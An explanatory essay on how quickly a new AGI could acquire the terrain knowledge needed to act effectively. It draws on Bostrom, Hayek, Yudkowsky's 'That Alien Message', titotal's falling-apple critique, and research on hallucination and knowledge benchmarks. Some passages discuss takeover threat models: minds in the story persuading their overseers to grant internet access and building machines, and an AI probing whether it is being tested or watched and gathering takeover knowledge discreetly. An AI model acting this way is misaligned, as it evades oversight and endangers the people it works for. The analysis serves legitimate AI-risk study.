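# How quickly could a new AGI learn enough about the world to act effectively?

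## What is the argument, and what would a new AGI need to know?

Intelligence is the capacity to reason, plan and learn, and knowledge is what that capacity has to work with. A brilliant general who takes command in a country he has no map of has plenty of intelligence but very little knowledge. He may out-think every enemy officer and still march his army into a marsh that any local farmer could have warned him about. He will learn the country, probably faster than a less intelligent general would, but he has to send out scouts, wait for them to come back and question people who may be lying to him, all while the enemy keeps moving.

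Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Some writers set a higher bar, such as Vinding (2020), who defines it in *When Machines Improve Machines* as a machine that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as any human. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that one might take over the world. Whether an AGI, or a superintelligence that soon followed it, could do anything on that scale depends partly on whether it would start in the general's position and how long it would stay there.

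Four more terms will recur. *Terrain knowledge* is knowledge of the physical, technical and social facts on which a plan's success depends. Some of it is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by practice and have not written down, such as a welder's or a diplomat's. The *knowledge gap*, or simply the gap, is the time between the building of an AGI and the point at which it knows enough, reliably enough, to act effectively on a large scale. Estimates range from days to decades. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others combined. The term is Bostrom's. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a set of reading-group notes on his book, gives his definition more starkly, as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

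*Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophy paper on machine agency, uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to change the world in order to attain one's goals. On that definition, an agent that lacks the knowledge to attain its goals is to that extent unintelligent, so a superintelligence must have whatever knowledge it needs. But the definition doesn't tell us how long a real machine would take to acquire that knowledge. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay sceptical of sudden AI takeovers, criticises the same reasoning, in which people assume that a system knows how to do something because it is superintelligent.

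A narrower sense of intelligence is more useful. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, a general capacity to learn and solve new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which comes with study. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a newsletter essay from late 2023, illustrates the difference with a gifted first-year physics student who learns quickly but is not yet good at physics problems. If 20 textbooks bring her to the frontier of the field, another 180 would teach her very little, since they mostly cover what she already knows. From then on, she has to make her own discoveries.

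### The argument step by step

Several writers have arrived at versions of the argument by different routes, and its central idea is older than AI. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning on the ground that the knowledge needed for good economic decisions lies scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows his own corner. Understanding AI applies the same objection to a superintelligent planner. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

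1. To act effectively against opponents who know their own world well, a system needs reliable terrain knowledge.
2. A new AGI lacks some of that knowledge.
3. Acquiring it takes time, and thinking faster does not remove all of that time.
4. Other people, and other AI systems, can act during that time.
5. So the length of the gap affects who has control.

The case for premise 1 often starts from chess. A chess engine has every relevant fact and the rules never change, so more computing power and better algorithms reliably produce better play. A military commander, by contrast, works with incomplete and partly false information, and finds out in battle which of his assumptions were wrong. A reader who replied to Understanding AI thought this contrast was overdrawn, because AlphaStar, an AI system for the strategy game StarCraft, plays better than almost all humans even though each side hides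 its forces from the other. The reader has a fair point about hidden information, but AlphaStar practised the same game it would later compete in, and nobody can replay a war or a coup to practise.

In an interview with Understanding AI, Bostrom accepted that the need for trial and error was a challenge, but suggested that a cleverer designer could avoid some of it. If one molecular structure works only when its maker has measured several quantities precisely, a smarter designer might choose another that works whatever their exact values, much as Lego bricks click into place without measurement. The planner therefore has some control over how much knowledge a plan requires. A general without a map, for example, can keep to the coast road, though his opponents can guess that he will. And a plan that works without detailed knowledge of molecules may still fail if the planner doesn't understand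 the people trying to stop it.

A new AGI could also rely on what its human allies know. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's notes, one commenter cites Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a few hundred Spaniards conquering empires of millions in lands they didn't know. Others reply that disease and the capture of leaders were responsible for much of this success, and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. A later commenter answers that an AGI could have such allies too, and might advise one human faction against another. None of the commenters frames this in terms of knowledge, but allies who have lived in a country all their lives know its terrain, so the AGI wouldn't need to know it as long as someone on its side did.

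Premise 2 is hard to deny in its weak form, because no system knows everything. The dispute is over how much a new AGI would lack and whether the missing knowledge matters. According to Understanding AI, a lot of economically important knowledge is in no public data set and exists only in people's heads and private databases; armies and arms manufacturers, for instance, know a great deal about making weapons and are unlikely to share it with a rogue AI. The history of Cyc, a long-running project to give a computer common-sense knowledge by entering it by hand, gives some reason for caution about such claims. Cyc was one topic in a debate on the speed of AI progress between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews. Today's most advanced systems don't need anything from Cyc, and training on text gave them far more knowledge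 than its engineers ever typed in, although it could not give them knowledge that nobody had recorded.

The sharpest disagreement is about premise 3. Understanding AI argues that people get knowledge from the world slowly and with a lot of help, and its model is Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good lamp filament. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) takes the other side. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of fast and dangerous AI progress, and Chollet is a software engineer who had argued that runaway self-improvement is impossible. The reply grants that any learner needs some experience before it can handle a specific problem, but argues that this doesn't establish how much, which could be three days or three decades.

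MIRI's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it became far stronger than any human, though people had spent centuries on the game. *Limits to Learning* accepts the example but disputes that it shows an AGI could learn about the world as quickly. Self-play gave the program practically unlimited data because a computer can reproduce Go exactly, whereas a simulated factory or election is only somebody's guess about the real one.

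A simple example shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for results that must come one after another. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the total from 110 days to just over 10, an elevenfold gain, and no further speed-up will bring it below 10. This minimum, set by the steps that cannot overlap, is called *serial time*. MIRI makes a similar allowance. It imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but without new physics or biology experiments, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. In the simple model above, that would mean about 2 per cent of the original working time does not shrink. These numbers are illustrative guesses and concern AI research, which needs little from the outside world. If half of a project is waiting, more intelligence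 spent on the same plan can at most halve its length. But a clever enough planner might, as Bostrom argues, find a different plan with less waiting in it.

Premise 4 is true as stated, but the time helps the people overseeing the system only if they know they need it. *Limits to Learning* claims that because nobody has ever taken over the world, a system would have no record to imitate and would have to collect the data by trying and failing in ways that people would notice. The essay adds that collecting the data discreetly is a skill that even a superintelligence would need to practice. This seems right for rehearsals of a takeover, but less convincing for the rest of terrain knowledge, much of which a system could pick up while doing the ordinary work its owners gave it. Rival developers can use the time without noticing anything, since they are already at work. As Bostrom argued, whether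 they can catch up depends on how far behind they are and how fast the leader is moving.

The conclusion is deliberately modest. A short gap would not by itself give an AGI control because, as KatjaGrace points out, copies of a very capable system may work for many different owners and never act as a unit. Nor would a long gap keep people in control if they used the time badly. Understanding AI draws a much stronger conclusion from similar premises. It argues that knowledge, unlike computing power, is not interchangeable, so rocket companies will have the best AI for rockets, chip companies will have the best AI for chips, and no single system will ever know enough to dominate the rest. If so, the gap never closes for any one AGI. This boldest version of the argument requires the owners of specialised knowledge to keep it to themselves indefinitely.

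### Five kinds of knowledge

How long a gap in knowledge lasts depends on what is missing, and terrain knowledge includes several kinds of things. The table sorts them, along with the general laws they rest on, by how a system could acquire them.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How a system acquires it |
|---|---|---|
| General laws | How the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure | Reading; for laws that nobody has found yet, inference and experiment |
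| Engineering know-how | Which filament lasts in a lamp, and how to make a thousand of them alike | Building and testing, or working with people who already can |
| Particular current facts | How much spare capacity a certain chip factory has this month | Observing, measuring, asking, or gaining access to private records, then checking again later |
| People and institutions | Whether a certain minister keeps a promise once it becomes costly | Studying past conduct, dealing with the people and seeing what they do |
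| The system's own situation | Whether it is running in a test, and who reads its logs | Reading what its developers let it see, or probing, which they may notice |

General laws are the easiest kind of knowledge to acquire today and perhaps the most powerful. MIRI imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in 1517, who could not recognise it as a way to cool a house because he does not know how temperature depends on pressure. Anyone can now look up that relation, which holds in every country and will still hold next year. Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the "man on the spot" rests instead on local facts that change, such as a factory's spare capacity.

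Know-how may be abundant and still out of reach. *Limits to Learning* recalls the Arctic expeditions whose members starved in places where Inuit families lived. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone else, but they did not know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make the right clothing, all knowledge that people nearby used every day. For knowledge about people and institutions, the nearest commercial parallel is the entrepreneur Eric Ries's advice, cited in Understanding AI, to build a crude version of a product early, because the only way to find out whether customers want it is to try to sell it to them.

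Discussions that compare an AGI with a scientist or a general tend to leave out the last row of the table. A general knows that the war is real, but an AI system may not know whether the network it sees belongs to a real company or is a copy that its developers built to test it, and the developers have good reason to keep it from finding out. Knowledge of its own workings also belongs in this row. A system trying to improve itself by rewriting its own code would have to learn which changes help, and *Limits to Learning* observes that mistakes in such research are likely to be fatal to the system doing it.

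Skill at acquiring one kind of knowledge may carry over only partly to the others. Understanding AI points out that extensive knowledge of French literature will not help anyone design a rocket. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, Hanson similarly thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, each less than fully general. If he is right, an AGI would have to learn each kind of knowledge in the table separately. MIRI emphasizes that some methods of learning suit more environments than others, and that a broad method keeps working in unfamiliar places. People could function on the Moon, for example, because past experience is a guide to the future there too. These views can both be true, since an AGI could bring its methods of learning to a new environment and still have to learn the facts about it.

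### Why "reliable" asks for more than "true"

Suppose the general finds two maps that disagree about a bridge. One is right, but having it does him almost no good because he cannot tell which one it is.

A belief is true if it matches the facts. It is reliable only if the system reached it by a method that would also have given the right answer in similar cases, and can tell it apart from beliefs it reached by worse methods. Present AI systems can give true answers without being reliable. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* reports on a January 2026 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who uses the term "artificial jagged intelligence" for the pattern in which a system answers one question excellently but is confidently wrong on another that differs only slightly in wording or context. In Gans's model, greater scale narrows the average distance between the points a system knows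 and so raises average quality. But a plan depends on how good the system's answers are at particular points, not on average.

Long plans make this worse. If a plan depends on 20 separate facts and the system has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each, its chance of being right about all of them is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent per fact, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent and that any one of them would make the plan fail, though a good planner will build in enough slack that most would not. The planner most needs to know which of the 20 beliefs is weakest, so that it can check that one or plan around it. That requires good *calibration*, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right.

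Unlike nature, opponents can deliberately make it harder for a new AGI to learn about the world. They can change a situation after the AGI has observed it, and they can plant false information for it to find.

How reliable an AGI's knowledge must be before it acts depends on the consequences of failure and on who would bear them. A commenter on KatjaGrace's notes supposes that, in the first years of the atomic bomb, an attack on the Soviet Union would have given the United States even odds of world dominance or destruction. The American government would probably have declined those odds, but an AI system with no aversion to risk and a very large goal might accept them. Such a system would act on worse knowledge than a cautious one, so it would act sooner and fail more often. How much a new AGI would still need to learn before acting therefore depends partly on its goals.

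### Intelligence and "techne"

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) is the fullest attempt to turn the contrast between intelligence and practical ability into a forecast. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same, so that ability rises sharply in a short time. Jebari and Lundborg use "intelligence" only for an individual's cognitive capacity. They use "techne", the Greek word for craft, for the more general ability to solve problems, including with the help of technological artefacts.

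*Limits to Learning* observes that human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, while human techne, or practical know-how, has improved considerably. It gives arithmetic as an example. Generations of Romans were no less intelligent than later Europeans, but they calculated with a clumsy system of numerals that had no zero, and the better system that eventually reached Europe came from outside. Modern people are so much more capable mostly because of the knowledge and techniques they inherit.

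Jebari and Lundborg also claim that techne varies more between people than intelligence does. They infer from this that if machine techne surpassed human techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive. Their reasoning seems to be that a machine must cross the whole human range, from the least capable person to the most, and that a wider range takes longer to cross at any given speed. They conclude that human organisations could control AI, and that researchers should look for ways to do so instead of assuming it is impossible.

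The inference is weaker than the distinction, because the time needed to cross a range depends on both its width and the speed of crossing, and the spread of techne among humans is evidence only of the width. Much of that spread presumably comes from unequal schooling, money and equipment, which a machine might acquire in bulk and then copy to every other machine of its type. Vinding gives a different reason to expect a slow transition. He argues that better machines depend on the whole economy of people and tools that produces them, so whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can. He grants that growth rates have jumped in the past, but recent trends in economic growth, particularly in computer hardware, make him sceptical of another jump.

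The main reply is that an AI can use existing tools, such as numerals and the internet, from the start without having to reinvent them. A year before Jebari and Lundborg's paper appeared, MIRI responded to Chollet's claim that "we are our tools" by asking why this should slow down an AGI with a fast and continuous connection to its own tools. Human techne grew slowly because people had to invent the tools, and a new AGI would not have to repeat that work. Recognising what a tool is for is also a matter of intelligence in the ordinary sense. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes a person told to collect apples from a tree who fails to realise that a nearby ladder would help. Most of us would call that person unintelligent, and a very intelligent system would rarely overlook such a useful tool.

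A new AGI would still need somebody to let it use existing tools. The reply that it could simply use them is strong for software, since a program can run other programs within seconds of being switched on. It is weaker for the machines that make advanced chips, which are extremely expensive, belong to people, and take know-how that the operators have and the manuals may lack. Understanding AI adds that people are reluctant to help with a project unless they understand what they are doing and why. MIRI answers by supposing that a system could design proteins to order, build its own biological machinery, and then no longer need most of what the human economy produces. That would remove its dependence on people if it could learn enough chemistry and biology to make the first such machine work without a long series of failures in somebody else's laboratory.

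## How much could it infer from very little evidence?

Whether a system could skip those failures depends partly on how much it could work out from evidence it already has. The best-known argument that it could work out a great deal is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. People record the flickers as ones and zeros. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, by which time they have about four million digits that seem to form a grid.

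When the next grid arrives ten years later, two theories about the first one remain. In one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step under fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the new grid fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading cellular automata. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, which forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expects.

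These humans stand for the AI. The senders are slow, not very bright aliens who are running our universe on a computer. The humans study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and get one of them to mix some vials that came in the post, which produces the first of several generations of tiny machines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

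Yudkowsky concludes that people, even Einstein, use evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would need at most three frames of a falling apple to think of general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. It might consider Newton's theory more likely, but relativity would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might even guess relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

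Yudkowsky accepts that a yes-or-no observation can eliminate, on average, at most half of the probability still spread over the possible explanations. Even at that rate, 30 perfectly chosen observations would pick out one explanation from a billion. An uncompressed high-definition video frame holds about 50 million bits, far more than the 500 or so that Yudkowsky, according to one commenter on a later critique, thinks the laws of physics would fit into. But most of the bits in a frame repeat one another or are irrelevant to the question, and he grants that a reasoner learns nothing new from such bits.

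The humans in the story have advantages besides skill at inference. They think tens of billions of times faster than the aliens. Once online, they read the aliens' physics papers, so they benefit from experiments already done. An early commenter also objected that the humans could make sense of the grids only because they had grown up in a rich world of their own. A mind that had never seen anything but the grids would have much less to start from.

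### Bayes's rule and its limit

Yudkowsky's superintelligence is "Bayesian", meaning that it revises its beliefs by a rule named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. P(H) is the *prior*, the probability the reasoner gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how probable it was overall, averaged across every hypothesis. The result, P(H | E), is the probability the reasoner should give the hypothesis now. To compare two hypotheses, divide one version of the formula by the other, and P(E) cancels:

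P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

Suppose a reasoner starts by giving Newton's theory a 50 per cent chance, general relativity 5 per cent, and the idea that things fall at a constant speed 45 per cent. Three frames show the apple speeding up, which eliminates the constant-speed idea. Newton's theory rises to about 91 per cent and relativity to about 9 per cent. Relativity's probability has nearly doubled, but it is still only one-tenth as likely as Newton's theory. Both theories predicted the same three frames, so the likelihood ratio (the first bracket on the right) equals 1 and their relative odds stay the same. Neither more frames of the same kind nor a cleverer reasoner would change those odds.

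Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the evidence fits more than one theory equally well. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict slightly different motion for a falling object, but near the Earth's surface the difference is roughly one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to register. Intelligence still helps, because a better reasoner thinks of more hypotheses and may notice that two of them differ somewhere nobody had thought to look. But once it has found every difference its data can show, the odds between the theories that still fit equally well depend only on its priors.

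The answer therefore depends a good deal on where the priors come from. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. No real machine can do this, because it requires infinite computing power. Favoring short programs also means assuming that the world is simple, which may be true of the laws of physics but not of the contents of a particular warehouse.

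### A physicist's objection

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim in detail in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal assumes that the system can decode the image files, and grants that it would learn an enormous amount from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its middle move farther than marks near its edge, and some disappear round one side while new ones appear on the other. From this the system might guess that the object is solid and three-dimensional. A third frame could show that the object is accelerating.

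After that the returns fall off quickly, much as they do in Yudkowsky's story. Frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A better camera doesn't help either if it isn't recording anything relevant. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel photograph of a dark room with the lens cap on is no more informative than one from a very cheap camera.

A webcam pointed at falling apples has a similar problem with gravity. Newton's theory has every mass attracting every other mass, but two apples that fall side by side speed up equally and do not visibly approach each other. A viewer who had never heard of the Earth might take this as evidence against Newton. Any attraction between the apples is much too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, with G as the gravitational constant:

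- Force: F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons
- Acceleration of each apple: a = F / m ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared
- Distance each apple moves in ten seconds: d = ½ × a × t² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres, or 1.3 nanometres

The post gives an acceleration about ten times too small, apparently because it does not divide the force by the apple's mass. Its estimate of five days for the apples to collide in empty space should therefore be about 30 hours. But its conclusion still holds. If one pixel covers half a millimetre of the scene, a movement of 1.3 nanometres is nearly 400,000 times too small to shift the image by a pixel. Over three frames of ordinary video, each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

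Meanwhile, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force that the post puts at about 0.02 newtons, billions of times stronger than the gravitational attraction between two apples. Averaging over an immense number of videos should cancel out random gusts, but two apples close together also change the flow of air between them. This may draw them slightly together, and the system could not tell that pull from gravity.

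To measure the gravitational attraction between the apples, the AGI would need a way to remove the air and everything else that could move them. Ordinary video wouldn't capture those conditions by chance. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he had to build a special apparatus. He used lead balls of about 160 kg, a rod hanging from a wire that twisted under very small forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

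The apple's fall is easy to see, but many theories could explain it. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force. Objects might carry a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them down. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. To reach Newton's explanation, the system has to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times more massive than the apple lies out of view. Even then, it could not check that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because it has seen the apple at almost the same distance from the Earth's centre throughout.

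The post also tricks its readers by using computer graphics for its pictures of an apple and of grass. The software that made them contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so a system that deduced relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the scene it was shown. Some commenters replied that the software's makers live in a world with real physics, so the images might still contain traces of it. That seems possible, but the system would then have to work out which features came from real physics and which from the software's shortcuts.

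### What the replies rescue

The most substantial reply concerns the priors. One commenter on titotal's post argued that Newton's theory has no right to a head start. Both theories predict an attraction that falls off with the square of the distance, at least very nearly, so even a clear observation of it would not favour either one. The response was that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write and less code to simulate. The commenter answered that ease of simulation is the wrong test, because physicists call a theory simple when its equations are short, even if nobody can solve them in general. Einstein's equations fit on one line:

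R_μν − ½ R g_μν + Λ g_μν = κ T_μν

The left side of Einstein's field equation describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. This might look about as simple as Newton's law to a mind as comfortable with curved geometry as people are with flat surfaces. The post's author replied that the short symbols stand for long expressions. Einstein also had good reasons to prefer his theory, including the known laws of electromagnetism and experiments on the speed of light, which three frames of an apple don't provide. Relativity was the simplest theory that fitted what Einstein knew, but a simpler one might fit the three frames.

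Neither side can settle this by pointing to the frames. As another commenter noted, a complete hypothesis also has to explain how the laws lead to these particular pixels, with a planet, an apple and a camera, and that part may take far more bits than the physics. A reasoner that minimises the total number of bits could end up with the wrong laws because they allow a simpler explanation of the camera.

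Other commenters thought the light was a better clue than the fall. A system might work out the laws of electromagnetism from shadows, reflections and the bending of light in water droplets, and from those laws work out relativity. This is the most promising route anyone suggested, but a webcam discards most of the information the system would need. It records only three totals for each point, for red, green and blue, and the full spectrum of the light cannot be recovered from them.

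Yudkowsky claimed only that a system would consider relativity, whereas the post argues against the stronger claim that a system could deduce it. The post already responds to this objection, arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and that what matters is whether the system could use its knowledge to achieve anything. The commenter who argued that relativity is simple declined to defend the three-frame claim.

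On the weaker reading, Yudkowsky may well be right. The spaceship explanation is close to Einstein's starting idea, that acceleration and gravity feel the same from the inside. A system that took all the rival explanations seriously would already have one of the premises of general relativity.

### Proposing a theory and knowing that it is true

Einstein's work on gravity shows how far a theory can go beyond the evidence available at the time. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, there was almost no observational evidence that a new theory of gravity was needed. The one known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to the pull of an unseen planet, Vulcan. Einstein was more troubled by a conflict between theories, because Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields.

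But Einstein started with much more than three pictures. He knew the laws of electromagnetism, and he knew that experimenters had looked for changes in the speed of light and found none. Others had established to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it. Even so, general relativity took him from 1907 to 1915. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, which delayed the work by two years. A faster and more careful thinker could have avoided most of that delay, because the mistake was in the reasoning and finding it required no new measurement.

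Zahavy argues that today's language models could probably derive the theory from Einstein's premises but could not have come up with the premises. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds many AI successes at prediction in physics, and some new formulas, but puts a question mark in place of an AI-made mathematical framework. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether an AI system can independently rediscover past breakthroughs. All three works concern the ability to propose theories, and an AGI might be much better at this than present systems.

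Acting on a theory takes more evidence than considering it. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, which relativity predicts and Newton's theory does not. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so a navigation system that ignored the effect would soon give wrong positions. A designer who gave relativity a 9 per cent chance would not know which clock rate to build in, but she would know what to measure, and one good clock in orbit would settle the question. This is probably the best argument for Yudkowsky's view as it applies to the knowledge gap. A system that already has the right hypothesis on its list needs far fewer experiments, because it can choose the ones that distinguish between the candidates.

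A system that predicts well may still lack that list. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. The network predicted the planets' positions with a score above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and one made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass.

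*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier network received its data, which hid the fact that neighbouring positions are close together. The researchers fixed this, then varied how far back the network could look. When it could use 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler did, but when it could use only two, it represented the gravitational force, as Newton did. The orbits obeyed the same law in both cases, so the difference came from an assumption the researchers had built in. The ellipse version also predicted more accurately over long stretches, so anyone choosing on that accuracy alone would have rejected the version that represented the force.

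These were small networks trained only on orbits, and an AGI could look for forces deliberately or read about them. But a belief that only predicts, such as that planets move in ellipses, is of limited use for planning. It works as long as the planets keep moving as they always have, but it doesn't help someone who wants to fire a rocket and change an orbit.

Astronomy is perhaps the best real example of learning a lot from very little. One commenter on titotal's post pointed out that astronomers detect planets around other stars from a slight, regular dimming of the starlight, and work out what stars are made of from their spectra. They can do this because physicists spent centuries on Earth finding out how light and matter behave. The same commenter noted that nobody can yet say where the islands are on one of those planets, or what any inhabitants find beautiful. General laws hold everywhere,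 so even a faint signal carries some trace of them. But the dimming of a star carries no trace of where a planet's islands are, and most terrain knowledge is similarly hard to infer from faint signals.

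## What would it know at the start, and what would be missing?

A new AGI could look up Earth's islands on online maps rather than having to infer where they are. Early writing about AI risk often assumed that an AGI would start with much less information. It described a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's name for a program that can understand and rewrite its own code to make itself more intelligent. In many versions, the seed AI starts out knowing almost nothing about the world, on a computer with no network connection, and has to learn about people through the limited communication its makers allow. The humans in Yudkowsky's story about the flickering stars are in roughly the same position.

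Today's systems start with far more. A *pretrained model* has learned from a very large body of text and other data before anyone uses it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, assumes that an AGI will descend from such models. It suggests that the system could start with knowledge of all public data and perfectly remember whatever it acquired later. The essay also defines an AGI as an agent with a vastly more accurate model of the world than a human has, at least in the domains that matter for competition over resources, which assumes that the AGI has already learned what it was missing. The suggestion about the starting point is more useful, because present models give some idea of how much public knowledge a system retains.

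### How pretraining stores facts

A language model learns facts by being trained to predict text, not by having people enter them one by one. Training software shows the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually comes next more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

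Each error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right continuation. Suppose the passage is about to give Einstein's birthday. A model that has learned only that birthdays are dates might give each of 365 days an equal chance, for an error of ln 365, or about 5.9. If it gives the right date a 90 per cent chance, the error falls to about 0.1. To make that prediction, the model's weights have to link Einstein's name to the date. This link is spread across many weights, which also help to store a great many other facts.

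A single mention of a fact in the training data usually changes a model's weights only a little. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but an ordinary engineer's may appear only once, in an obituary, so the model is less likely to learn it. Spelling and grammar are easier to learn because they follow patterns, and every sentence provides more examples of them. Birthdays follow no pattern, and neither do many of the local facts that plans depend on.

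Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out how much error to expect from facts of this kind. A hallucination, in this field, is a plausible falsehood that a model produces. Their proof starts from the observation that writing true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, since a model's own probabilities can serve as a test of which is which. Where a model would do badly on the test, it must also make errors when it writes. For arbitrary facts, they show that with at least 99 per cent probability:

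error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that give a fact found nowhere else in the training data. E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. For example, if the training data are 100 million statements about birthdays, a fifth of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, each person has 364 possible wrong dates, and δ is zero, then the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 per cent. That holds even if every statement in the training data is true. Real training data also contain errors, some of them deliberate, which a model may repeat.

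A model could in principle memorise facts mentioned only once, but these facts set the limit because they indicate how many others are missing altogether. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen most of the species on her list only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen at all.

More intelligence removes some errors, but not those caused by missing facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered either two or three. A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Reasoning can't correct that error if the model has never come across the date.

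The record also stops at a *training cutoff*, the date after which a model's training data contain nothing, or almost nothing. The last months before the cutoff are usually thinly covered too, because people keep writing about an event for years afterwards. A model can't learn from its weights alone that a minister resigned last week. Developers can train it further on new documents, but Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which such training at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

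### How much does a model remember?

The most informative current test of this is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out the easy and ambiguous ones. The model cannot search and is told to answer only if it is confident. One question calls for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 is wrong.

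The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Partial answers and refusals count as zero. Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions the model gets right, and a hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions that it gets wrong instead of refusing or answering partially. A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high hallucination rate if it guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

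SimpleQA is OpenAI's test of short factual questions, which Google has since cleaned up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the new version in *SimpleQA Verified*. The new version has 1,000 questions on subjects from politics to sport, and most of the answers are a date, person, number or place. Google's score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Epoch reports only the share of all questions answered correctly.

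The choice of score can change which model wins and by how much. If one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while another answers only 50 and gets 40 right, the first wins on accuracy, by 50 to 40. The second wins narrowly on Google's score, by 53 to 50, and by a wide margin on the Omniscience Index, by 30 to 0.

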